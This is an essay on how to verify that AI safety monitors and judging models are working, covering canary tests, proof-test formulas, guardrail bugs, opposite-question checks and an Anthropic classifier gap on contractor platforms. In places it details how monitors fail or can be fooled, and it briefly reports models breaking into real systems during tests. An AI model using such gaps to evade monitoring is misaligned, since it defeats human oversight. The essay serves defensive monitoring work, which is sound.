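
If a judging model starts scoring every command as harmless, the gate still receives a valid clearance for each one and reports no faults. A clearance proves that the monitor answered, but not that it would have flagged a dangerous command.

The monitor needs testing, like a window contact that may be stuck. In a known-positive test, someone sends an obvious violation, such as a command to delete a company's backups, and checks that the monitor flags it. Many engineers call such a violation a canary.

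### Proof tests

A fuel tank may have a safety valve that closes if the level gets too high. The valve can stay open for years, and one that has jammed open looks just like a working one. The UK Health and Safety Executive's guidance *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* explains that the probability of such a hidden failure grows until somebody finds and repairs it. Plants therefore run periodic proof tests to reveal failures that a safety system can't detect by itself.

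Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, show how to relate the time between tests to the risk. Their measure is the average probability of failure on demand, which is also the average share of time for which the system could not respond. If hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability that the system has failed by time t after a successful test is 1 − e^(−λt). Averaged over a test interval T, this is

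(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt ≈ λT/2,

as long as λT is small. The probability of a failure during the interval is about λT, and on average the failure happens halfway through and stays hidden for the other half.

Suppose an AI monitor breaks silently once in 1,000 days, so λ = 0.001 per day.

| Time between tests | Average probability that the monitor is dead | Average time a failure stays hidden |
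|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.015 | 15 days |
| 1 day | 0.0005 | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | 0.00002 | 30 minutes |

In the earlier example, the monitor flagged 35 commands a day. If it failed, an average of about 525 such commands would get through before a monthly test revealed the failure, compared with fewer than one with hourly tests. Hourly tests are realistic for software because an extra call to a judging model costs little, whereas testing a valve by closing it completely can shut down a plant.

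The formula does not include repair time. If the system keeps running without protection during repairs, Lundteigen and Rausand add λ times the average repair time. If repairs take a day on average, this term is 0.001, about 50 times the figure for hourly tests, so testing every minute instead would gain almost nothing. The term disappears if the gate holds all commands until the monitor is working again.

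Software is also unlikely to fail at a constant rate, because it probably breaks most often when somebody changes it. A test right after each update is therefore more useful than one at a random time.

Lundteigen and Rausand recommend their measure for systems that have to act less than once a year, which may include a monitor for attempts to build biological weapons. HSE uses failures per hour for systems in constant demand. A monitor with 35 violations a day to catch is outside Lundteigen and Rausand's recommendation, because the next violation will usually arrive before the next hourly test. For that monitor, 0.00002 is best read as the share of all violations that get through because the monitor isn't working.

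### Tests that miss faults or cause them

The most important assumption is that the test is perfect. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, list what this means: the test conditions match a real emergency, and the test reveals every hidden failure and introduces no new ones. They call the share of failures that a test can reveal its coverage, c. The remaining failures stay hidden until a full overhaul, which happens at a longer interval L. The average probability of failure becomes

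cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2.

Suppose an hourly test covers 80% of an AI monitor's failures and a complete test takes place once a year. The first term, for failures the hourly test covers, is negligible. The second, for failures it misses, is 0.2 × 0.001 × 365/2, or about 0.037. A complete test once a month would do better even without the hourly test, at 0.015. In an HSE example of a plant with partial tests, the untested part accounts for most of the probability of failure after four years.

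A test that sends items straight to the judging model has low coverage because it skips capture and routing. It would pass even if the logging code had stopped copying the agent's commands. Each test item should start where real items start, as a command from an agent.

Sampling makes it harder to test a monitor with known violations. If a monitor samples 0.02% of traffic, only one test item in 5,000 will reach it. Forcing the item into the sample makes the test practical but leaves the sampling step untested, so the gate still has to count how many verdicts it should have received.

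A test can disable the device it checks. On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, England. At 03:05 the tank's gauge stuck at a reading too low to trigger its three alarms. A separate switch should have stopped the flow when the level got too high. The switch had a test lever, which a padlock was supposed to hold in the working position after testing.

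According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by the UK regulators of major hazards, the contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only for preventing tampering and left it off, so after each periodic test the lever was either in the position that disabled the switch or free to fall into it. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped, and the explosion injured over 40 people. An AI monitor is disabled in the same way if nobody restores its threshold after a test. A second test item, sent once everything should be back in place, would reveal the mistake.

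### Threat image projection at airports

Airports insert known positives into security officers' daily work. With threat image projection, a computer adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, bomb or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that these systems typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags. An officer who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the computer immediately reveals whether it had projected one. If it had, the officer examines the bag again without the projection. The computer records every hit and miss, and EU rules require extra training for officers whose hit rate is too low.

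A second purpose of the projections is to give officers something to find. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, and real bombs are extremely rare. Known violations could help the people who review an AI monitor's flags in the same way. They probably do little for a judging model that scores each item separately, because it can't get used to seeing no violations.

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projections that 728 officers at one European airport examined over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. The projection scores predicted the covert results. A hit rate one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

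The officers found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for projections. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against expecting an officer who scores 90% on projections to find 90% of real threats. Projection scores are more useful for comparing officers or following changes over time. The study did not test whether projections make officers better at their work.

The scores also became less informative. In the first half-year, about 93 projections per officer were enough to distinguish stronger officers from weaker ones with acceptable reliability. By the last half-year it took 189, because more officers were scoring near the maximum. They may have become more skilled or come to recognise the images; both explanations fit the data. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

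Officers can also recognise a projection because it looks wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 projections and judged 34% to contain a visual flaw or an implausible scene. Examples included a bomb that seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe and guns lying in plain view on top of a small purse. If officers learn to look for such flaws, their scores will be a poor measure of how well they detect real threats.

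The damage from image artifacts seems small so far. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the same images to 83 other officers. Threats at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to find, but those that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, the miss rate at the airport would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%.

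The difficulty of the test items can matter much more for software. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026), a paper on software that keeps developing itself, tests a quality gate by planting bad reports that it should reject. The gate caught every obvious fake, such as a yield of 999,999%, in all 163 rounds. In the first round, however, it caught only 33% of the subtler reports, such as those of real events that had already ended, and 67% of those that combined real data with false conclusions. A test with only the obvious fakes would have given a perfect score from the start. The gate later caught all the subtler reports too, but its developers had added new checks by then, so the same reports may now be a poor guide to how it handles unfamiliar ones.

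An operator can test a monitor with both obvious and subtle violations. Missing an obvious violation is strong evidence that something has broken, while missing a subtle one may only reflect the monitor's ordinary limits.

### Canary contracts

A monitor can recognise a test item and still fail to stop it. Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, reproduced an example in NeMo Guardrails, a framework for adding safety checks to language-model applications. A detector found a forbidden pattern in the model's output and returned `is_match=true`, but the framework let the output through because the code to block matched outputs was missing. A better detector or a harder test item would not have changed this. After a repair added the missing code, the framework blocked the same output.

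Liao searched public code repositories for repairs of this kind and ran the software from just before and just after each one. The test, which Liao calls a canary contract, has five parts:

- the two versions of the software
- the safety check that should have caught the item
- the place where the tester puts the item
- a *visibility check*, which asks whether the monitor saw the item
- a *decision check*, which asks whether the right action followed

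In the NeMo case, the older version passes the visibility check but fails the decision check. With other faults, the item never reaches the monitor. Liao counted a case only if the older version missed the item while still running normally and the newer version caught it. This excluded crashes and checks that failed closed.

The test items are simple, such as the name of a forbidden tool or a fake password, but their placement determines which gaps they can reveal. Suppose a framework starts accepting requests in a new field that its monitor doesn't read. If a tester puts a forbidden phrase in both the old field and the new one, it will still be blocked because the monitor reads the old field. The test reveals the gap only if the phrase appears in the new field alone.

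Liao confirmed 18 cases in 11 groups of projects and sorted them into four families by the first link that broke.

| Family | Cases | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | 5 | The evidence is attached to a different object from the one the monitor reads | An analyser matches a nested tool call but discards the match, because only the outer message has the label "pending" |
| Adapter | 5 | The monitor's positive result doesn't lead to an action | NeMo's detector finds a match and the output goes through |
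| Authority | 4 | Two sources describe one event and the monitor relies on the wrong one | The text looks harmless while a separate field contains the tool call |
| Surface | 4 | The framework adds a new kind of content, or produces content after the check | A check that reads only text misses an image |

In 14 of the 18 cases, the fault affected enforcement, for example by letting a tool run past the point where a person should have approved it. The other four affected the evidence available to evaluators, safety prompts or logs. Liao also compared several kinds of test on five of the cases. Ordinary tests of whether the application worked passed in all five. A visibility check alone did not expose the NeMo fault or a similar one in the Haystack framework.

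These cases don't measure how common such faults are, because Liao chose bugs that had already been found and fixed and were practical to reproduce. A random batch of 55 accepted code changes contained no such faults. In a later search of 300 recent change requests, using rules fixed in advance, Liao confirmed one more case and left three unresolved. These searches don't give a failure rate for monitors in use either, because most changes to a framework have nothing to do with its monitors.

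The study also doesn't show that any of these checks had worked before. In eight cases the framework had added a new kind of content that an existing policy should have covered, so the check may never have worked for that content. A team that tests only the paths it already uses would miss such a gap. The team needs a new test item whenever a framework adds a way to carry a request, a response or a tool call.

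### Sabotage validation

Another method is to deliberately cause the problem a guard should catch. The operators of the personal-assistant agent that Wu studied do this for every new guard, confirm that it raises an alarm, and then undo the damage. Wu calls this sabotage validation. Besides the 67 empty checks, it exposed guards that searched for a piece of text and found it in their own code, and tests that shared a wrong assumption with the code they tested.

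This method can also test fault signals, which a known-positive item can't do while the monitor is working. An operator can stop the judging model and check whether the gate reports a missing verdict for the next command. The operator can also remove the logging code from one tool, which should produce a mismatch between the gate's count and the server's. If either test produces no fault signal, the fault detection it was meant to trigger has failed.

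Sabotaging a separate copy of the system avoids the risk of leaving the real monitor disabled by mistake, as happened to the switch at Buncefield. But the copy may differ from the original. Wu's operators once checked a repair only on their development system, and it failed twice in one day on the real one. A sensible compromise is to try each sabotage on a copy first, then repeat the safest ones on the live system and use a test item afterwards to confirm that everything works again.

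Wu also reports a larger exercise with 16 acts of sabotage, of which ten repeated past incidents and six probed suspected weaknesses. The system did not detect all 16 on the first run, but it did after the operators added guards. The final result shows that the new guards work against those 16 problems, but it provides little evidence about weaknesses that nobody had suspected.

### How many tests are enough?

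A healthy monitor will sometimes miss a test item. Suppose it catches 95% of them. If the operator tests it hourly and reports a fault after every miss, there will be an average of 1.2 false reports a day. The operator can avoid most of these by sending more items immediately after a miss and reporting a fault only if the monitor misses those too. If the misses are independent, the probability that a healthy monitor misses three in a row is 0.05³, or 0.000125.

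| Misses in a row before a fault report | Probability with a working monitor | False reports with hourly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.2 a day |
| 2 | 0.0025 | One every 17 days |
| 3 | 0.000125 | One every 333 days |
| 4 | 0.00000625 | One every 18 years |

The monitor in this example breaks only once in 1,000 days. If three misses triggered a report, the operator would get about three false reports and one real one over that time. Requiring a fourth miss would make about 87% of the reports real and would take only one more call to the judging model.

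The extra items have to differ from the first. If the operator sends the same text four times, a judge that misses it once will probably miss it every time, so four misses provide little more evidence than one. Four different commands to delete files are better, but the judge may be bad at detecting that whole category. That weakness is worth finding, but it needs a different repair from the one needed when a monitor has stopped working. A mixture of deletions, leaked passwords and unauthorised payments helps the operator tell the two problems apart.

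Successful tests give a limit on how often the monitor misses. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of n detections without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate still compatible with the results at 95% confidence, and for large n it is close to

m = 3/n.

If a monitor is tested every hour for a month and detects all 720 violations, its miss rate is probably below about 0.4%. After one day, with 24 detections, the same calculation shows only that the miss rate is probably below about 12%. Showing that a monitor misses fewer than one item in a thousand takes about 3,000 detections in a row.

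The limit applies only to items like those in the test. A monitor that detects 3,000 copies of "delete all backups" may still miss most real violations, just as the officers did worse with real weapons than with projected ones. The count also has to restart after an update, because the earlier detections came from a different monitor. A monitor that flags everything would also pass every known-positive test, although its operator would soon notice so many flags.

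### Test items in live traffic

If a test item always has the same text, the monitoring program may have stored the verdict from an earlier call and can return "flagged" every hour without calling the judging model, even if that model stopped working weeks ago. A small change to each item, such as a new folder name, prevents this. Brady's Springdrift similarly uses new random tokens for every request in its two probes for hijacked models.

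The test also has to check that the flag gets from the monitor to the alert channel. During the nine-hour outage in Wu's study, one program detected that the gateway was down but wrote its warning only to a log, so a test that ended at detection would have passed. A test item can show that a flag reaches the alert channel, while a heartbeat shows only that messages can reach it.

If reviewers received all 24 hourly tests each day along with 35 real flags, about 41% of the flags they saw would be tests, and they might start to assume that an alarming flag was just another test. Software can instead confirm each hour that the test flag reached the right channel, while reviewers receive about three unannounced tests a week. These would make up roughly 1% of their flags, at the low end of the range for airport projections. As at the airport, the system should reveal each test as soon as the reviewer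 has responded.

Test items can also distort records. Unless somebody removes them, the daily report in this example will show 59 flags instead of 35, and an investigator may later mistake a planted command for a real attack. It is safer to keep a list of the test items' IDs outside the monitoring pipeline and exclude those items when compiling the report than to label them as tests. The judging model could read the label, and if any program treated labelled items more leniently, an attacker could copy it.

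The most serious risk is that a test item does real damage. A test command to delete the backups is supposed to reach the gate, and a broken monitor will clear it. The gate therefore also needs the list of test IDs so it can refuse to execute those commands whatever the verdict. A monitor that reads records after the fact has no gate to stop the command, so the command must itself be harmless, such as one that deletes an empty folder named "backups". But a capable judge may notice that the folder is empty and correctly decline to flag the command.

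## Can two opposite questions serve as a complementary pair?

With hourly known-positive tests, a judging model that answers "no" to every question can clear every command for up to an hour before the fault is detected. A pair of opposite questions can catch the fault sooner because it checks the judge on every command. The gate sends the judging model "Does this command violate the policy?" and, in a separate call, "Does this command comply with the policy?" A working judge should answer "yes" to exactly one, so two matching answers indicate a fault, as do matching signals from the two contacts of a safety switch.

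The two questions have to go in separate calls. If the model answered both in a single reply, it would write the second answer after seeing the first and could just reverse it. The second answer would then add no information, like a second signal that an inverter in the control cabinet derives from the first.

Together, the two questions also have to cover every case. If the policy says nothing about renaming folders, a careful judge might answer that renaming one neither violates the policy nor complies with it. Logicians call two statements contraries when they can both be false but can't both be true. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, note the same problem with "they should" and "they should not". A prompt can avoid this problem by stating that any command that doesn't violate the policy complies with it.

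### The pair under five faults

Suppose the agent issues its command to delete a company's backups. The right answers are "yes" to the question about violation and "no" to the question about compliance. The table shows what the gate receives instead under five faults.

| Fault | Violates? | Complies? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model always answers "no" | no | no | Fault |
| Both replies are empty | (empty) | (empty) | Fault |
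| The parser swaps "yes" and "no" on the first question | no | no | Fault |
| The parser swaps "yes" and "no" on both questions | no | yes | Command cleared |
| The parser writes "safe" into both channels | no | yes | Command cleared |

A model that always answers "no" would clear every command if it were asked only the first question. Asking the second question too would expose the failure on the first command it judges, because it would answer "no" to both.

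An empty reply is neither "yes" nor "no", so the gate reports a fault as long as no program replaces the blank. If a parser replaced every blank with "no", the gate would still report a fault, because the two answers would match when they should be opposite. But if the error-handling code returns "safe" whenever a call fails, it records "no violation" in one channel and "complies" in the other. These answers are consistent, so the gate accepts them even though neither came from the model. Programs must therefore leave blanks unfilled until the gate has compared the two replies.

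The pair of questions can reveal swapped labels only if the swap affects just one question. If it affects both, every verdict is reversed, so the gate allows the deletion and flags nearly all the harmless commands. The operator would notice thousands of flags, but only after the deletion. Answers that include their meaning make such a mix-up less likely. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), a study of safety judges, uses prompts that ask for "YES-UNSAFE" or "NO-SAFE" instead of a bare yes or no. If the two questions here required "YES-VIOLATES" and "YES-COMPLIES", a program that stored each answer in the other's field would find an invalid label there.

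The pair also misses a blank prompt, which a judge can reasonably call compliant, but the hash in the clearance catches that fault.

### Do working models give opposite answers?

If a healthy judge often gave the same answer to both questions, the pair would mostly produce nuisance faults. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) come closest to testing whether this happens in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. They gave 29 models short reasoning problems about words such as "probably" and "might", and asked about each conclusion in opposite forms, such as "Is it true that...?" and "Is it false that...?" Many models favoured one answer however the question was phrased. On valid conclusions, the very small Qwen3 0.6B correctly answered "yes" to 99.7% of the affirmative questions but got only 16% of the reversed questions right, because it kept answering "yes".

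Average accuracy hides this habit, so Hasan and colleagues measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where "yes" was correct and questions where "no" was correct, and reported the lower of the two. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a coin flip scores 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675.

These scores probably understate what a monitor could achieve. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and some of their items lack a clean opposite. If somebody *might* be at a party, it doesn't follow that they probably will be, or that this is false. A careful reader could answer "no" to both questions, and the benchmark would mark one of those answers wrong.

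Accuracy depended heavily on wording. Gemma 4 31B scored 100% (rounded) when the questions were "Is it valid to conclude that...?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" With "Does it follow that...?" and "Does it not follow that...?" it scored 50%, which is what a model gets by giving the same answer to both. Across all 29 models, accuracy was 52.3% on questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% on the same questions with "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. Hasan and colleagues suggest that "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement. "Comply" is therefore likely to be a better opposite of "violate" than "not violate", but an operator should test the exact wording on the exact model.

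Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models "Do you agree that...?" and "Do you disagree that...?", mostly about legal texts in English. Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards "no" whichever question they get, but the published counts suggest that four of the five lean towards "yes". Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to 1,289 of the 3,394 English "agree" questions and to 3,125 of the matching "disagree" questions. A coherent model would answer "yes" to one question in each pair, for a total of 3,394. Llama's total was 4,414, an excess of 1,020, so it must have answered "yes" to both questions on at least 30% of the items. For three other models the excess is between 20% and 28%, and GPT-4o falls 2% short. Braun's conclusion seems to come from comparing "no, I don't disagree", which means accepting the statement, with earlier answers that rejected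 it.

Newer models still have trouble with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 examples from six benchmarks by adding words such as "not" and "never" to ordinary questions. "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" They tested eight models. When the models had answered the original question correctly, they repeated that answer to the negated question 37% to 71% of the time. The figure was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

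The six open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident of it. Yoon and colleagues traced the computation inside four of them and found that negation weakens the original answer and strengthens a favourite alternative, such as Paris. If the original answer has strong enough support, the model still gives it. If yes-or-no questions worked the same way, false faults would be most common on the commands the judge was surest about. The evidence is indirect, though, because these were open questions with many acceptable answers, and "comply" contains no "not".

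It is unclear how much reasoning helps. In *Aligning with Logic*, an earlier study, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked ten models to compare two items and then asked the reverse question. When the models answered directly, their judgements were consistent between 39% and 91% of the time, depending on the model and task. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not generally improve consistency. Elkins and Chun found a clearer benefit in a model trained to reason. They measured how much a model's rate of endorsing an action changed across four wordings, and the largest shift for Grok 4.1 was 47 percentage points without reasoning and 20 with it.

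### Unstable and stuck judges

A judge may also give equal answers because its verdicts vary from call to call. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine frontier models on 14 judging tasks, including detecting unsafe and toxic text. It measured how often a verdict changed when the researchers repeated the prompt, added a random string to it or reversed the order of two arguments. On average, 2% to 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. The items were deliberately borderline, so the rate on ordinary commands is probably lower. Even a judge that understood both questions perfectly would therefore sometimes answer them inconsistently.

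The same study suggests that when the two answers are equal, showing them to the judge and asking it to reconsider is a bad idea. Scripted objections changed between 25% and 71% of verdicts, and a second model arguing against the verdict changed between 62% and 91%. On tasks with known answers, 56% to 63% of the changes caused by scripted objections went from right to wrong, as did 70% of those caused by the second model. It is safer for the gate to ask both questions again in fresh calls, or to send the command to a person.

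Some inconsistency comes from forcing a doubtful judgement into a definite answer. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that score one text above another and then fail to prefer it in a direct comparison. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, this happened in 23.32% of pairs. The paper also found a 15.22% rate of broken chains, in which the judge prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C, or calls A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C. Its method uses the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer instead of only its top choice, and combines the results from both orders of presentation. This reduced the two rates to 14.89% and 4.40%.

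Probabilities could help with opposite questions too. The probability of "yes" to the violation question and the probability of "yes" to the compliance question should add up to about 1. If they are 0.52 and 0.51, the gate receives two "yes" answers, but the sum of 1.03 suggests that the judge is uncertain rather than broken. A judge stuck on "no" might give 0.1 for both, and the sum of 0.2 is clearly wrong. The gate has to check the sum before it combines the answers. Otherwise, the stuck judge's first answer implies a 10% chance of a violation and its second implies 90%, and the average of 50% looks like an ordinary borderline command. However, *Jagged Judges* notes that many providers no longer reveal these probabilities.

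Repeating the same question would not detect a judge stuck on one verdict, though it would be simpler than asking two opposite questions. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models judge answers to about 350 prompts, along with translations of those answers into five languages. Command A's verdicts on whether advice in areas such as finance was safe matched across languages 98.67% of the time. But Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.09. Command A gave nearly every answer the same verdict, so most of its verdicts would have matched by chance. GPT-4o mini's verdicts matched 100% of the time, and alpha was undefined, presumably because the verdict never varied.

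The study did not use opposite questions. They would immediately expose a judge that always answers "no", but not one that considers everything safe, because that judge would always answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second.

### The disagreement rate

Suppose a judge gets each question wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent. Exactly one answer is wrong on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of items. The two answers are then the same, which counts as a disagreement because they imply opposite verdicts. Both answers are wrong on 0.05², or 0.25%, of items, and the gate then receives a consistent but wrong verdict.

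Errors are unlikely to be fully independent when one model reads the same command twice. If e is the error rate on each question and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

disagreements = 2(1 − ρ)e(1 − e)

wrong on both = e² + ρe(1 − e).

| Judge | Disagreements | Wrong on both |
|---|---|---|
| 5% errors, independent | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| 5% errors, correlation 0.5 | 4.75% | 2.6% |
| 5% errors, fully shared | 0% | 5% |
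| Stuck on "no" | 100% | 0% |

If both questions produce errors on exactly the same items, the second question doesn't improve accuracy. Using a different model for each question may help, though different models also share some mistakes. However correlated the errors are, the pair still detects a judge stuck on "no", because exactly one of the two questions should be answered "yes" for every item.

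A single disagreement is weak evidence of a breakdown. In the earlier example of 10,000 commands a day, independent errors would produce about 950 disagreements. If 35 of the commands are violations, only about three of those disagreements would involve a violation. If the prior probability that the judge is stuck is 1%, one disagreement raises it to just under 10%, and three in a row raise it to about 92%.

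The disagreement rate over many items is far more informative about a monitor's health than any single disagreement. Over 1,000 commands, the healthy judge should produce about 95 disagreements, with a standard deviation of about nine, and the stuck judge would produce 1,000. A partial fault would also be noticeable. If the error rate on one question rose from 5% to 15%, the expected number of disagreements would rise to 185. This conclusion is an inference from the arithmetic, and none of the studies above tested it on a monitor in use.

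By the same reasoning, a sudden fall in the disagreement rate is also a warning. When the parser writes "safe" into both channels, every pair is coherent and disagreements stop. A judge that normally disagrees with itself on 9.5% of commands would go 100 commands without a disagreement only about once in 20,000, so tracking the rate can reveal a fault that checking each pair separately would miss. The rate would also fall if somebody merged the two calls into one to save money. This check works best when the healthy rate is fairly high. If it is only 0.1%, the gate would need about 3,000 commands without a disagreement before their absence strongly suggested a fault.

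The gate should count "yes" to both questions separately from "no" to both, because these errors cancel out in a combined measure. Elkins and Chun used such a measure when they asked 16 models about 14 moral dilemmas, with 30 samples for each wording. They added each model's rate of agreement with "they should" to its rate of agreement with "they should not", so a coherent model's total is 1. Four small open models fell short by 0.54 on average because they tended to reject both statements. The American commercial models fell short by 0.08, and the Chinese group exceeded 1 by 0.16. Calculating this total doesn't require matching individual answers, but a judge that answered "yes" to both questions on 10% of commands and "no" to both on another 10% would still have a total of 1, despite a disagreement rate of 20%.

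The rate can change without a fault, for example when the agent starts a new kind of work with more borderline commands. To check for a fault, an operator can put both questions to a fixed set of old commands. If the rate has changed there too, the judge or the program around it has probably changed. Changes in the rate should go to the engineers, like other fault reports, while the individual commands get a second look.

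### Coherent answers can be wrong

Researchers have already tried to use coherence to find out what is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a model's knowledge in its internal activations without any human labels. They took a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and made two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe then assigned each text a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. They trained the probe to minimise

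(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A useless probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second term rewards it for pushing one probability close to zero. Across ten datasets and five models, the method's average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after adjusting for their bias towards one label.

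The loss doesn't determine which side means "yes". If a confident, consistent probe reverses all its answers, the loss stays the same, just as the opposite-question pair stays coherent when a parser swaps the labels on both questions. In their tests, Burns and colleagues scored both labellings and kept the more accurate one, which requires knowing the answers.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the consistency condition perfectly, although Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to do so. For example, a probe can set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for every question that ends with the word "Banana", and do the reverse for every other question. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero even though the probe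 has learned nothing about the answers.

They then showed that this happens in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews, and the probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, no better than chance. Many of the probes had learned to detect the added word instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion rather than whether the review was positive.

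Later work also suggests that consistency contributed less than the method's name implies. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes with only one of the two terms on five datasets where the full method reached 87% to 100% accuracy. The consistency term alone gave 60% to 70%, and the confidence term alone gave 81% to 100%. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) attributes the method's success to the paired texts rather than to the loss.

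*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this method and several others under harder conditions. One set of tests used sequences of computer commands of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe, since real traffic contains few attacks. Others added distracting features or questions with no definite answer. No method performed reliably well on any of the three challenges.

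Most of these results don't carry over directly, because contrast-consistent search trains a probe on activations, whereas the gate only compares a model's answers. But the logic of Farquhar and colleagues' proof still applies. Any rule that sorts commands into two groups can produce coherent answers to the two questions. A judge that counted a command as a violation only if it contained the word "password" would always answer the two questions consistently, yet it would clear the deletion of the backups. A comment inside the command, such as "approved by the owner", could play Alice's role and mislead the judge on both questions.

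A known-positive test catches the "password" rule because the right answers are known in advance. The gate sends the judge both questions about a planted deletion and accepts only "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. Planting a deletion with the false comment would test for the other weakness.

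## Would these measures have caught Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap?

From May 2025 to April 2026, a known-positive test sent through Anthropic's public interface would probably have shown that its biological-weapons classifiers were working, but the same test sent from a contractor's account would have bypassed them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) made this gap public on 14 August 2026.

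### One setting on the contractors' platforms

The classifiers are meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and Anthropic first released models with them in May 2025. The company also uses outside vendors whose workers talk to its models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from these vendors' platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

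A setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use caused the gap. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so no flagged exchange reached a reviewer. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the classifiers themselves were faulty.

The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the workers, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat models. Most of the workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example as a red-teamer (someone paid to try to make a model misbehave).

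Neither The Next Web nor the security blog's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains how Anthropic found the gap. In the same month, an outside tip alerted the company to a few contractors who had obtained an access key on the same platforms. The key let them use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks, also without the biological classifiers. Investigating the tip could have led Anthropic to the larger gap, but neither account connects the two.

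### What the later review found

Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. It used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, to read every message people had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Reported as read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams on the same infrastructure | 757 | None |
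| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. It argues that serious help with a weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks.

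The review is good evidence about the 62 transcripts but weaker evidence about the 378 red-teaming ones. If 35 of those 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 5% of the time. Reading more might not have helped much, because an attacker hired as a red-teamer could send the same messages as an honest colleague.

The argument from short conversations also has a weakness, because someone with thousands of exchanges can spread a project over many short conversations. Anthropic similarly argues, in defending its retention of customers' data for 30 days, that requests that look harmless one at a time can add up to work on a weapon. A review that flags transcripts individually could miss that pattern. The commentator thezvi (2026) adds in *Anthropic Risk Report* that one answer could matter a great deal to somebody stuck on a single step. Anthropic is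 still probably right that no harm resulted, but the main reason may be that very few people want to build such weapons.

### A corrected rating

Anthropic published an earlier risk report in February 2026, while the gap was still open. It rated the risk as very low and, as Anthropic now admits, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company has since raised its assessment of the February risk to low. It also says the discovery of the gap points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

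Other failures support that admission. thezvi describes misconfigured filters that let a set of transcripts about deceptive AI behaviour into Anthropic's training data for several model generations before anyone noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic found three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, but it had started looking only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own.

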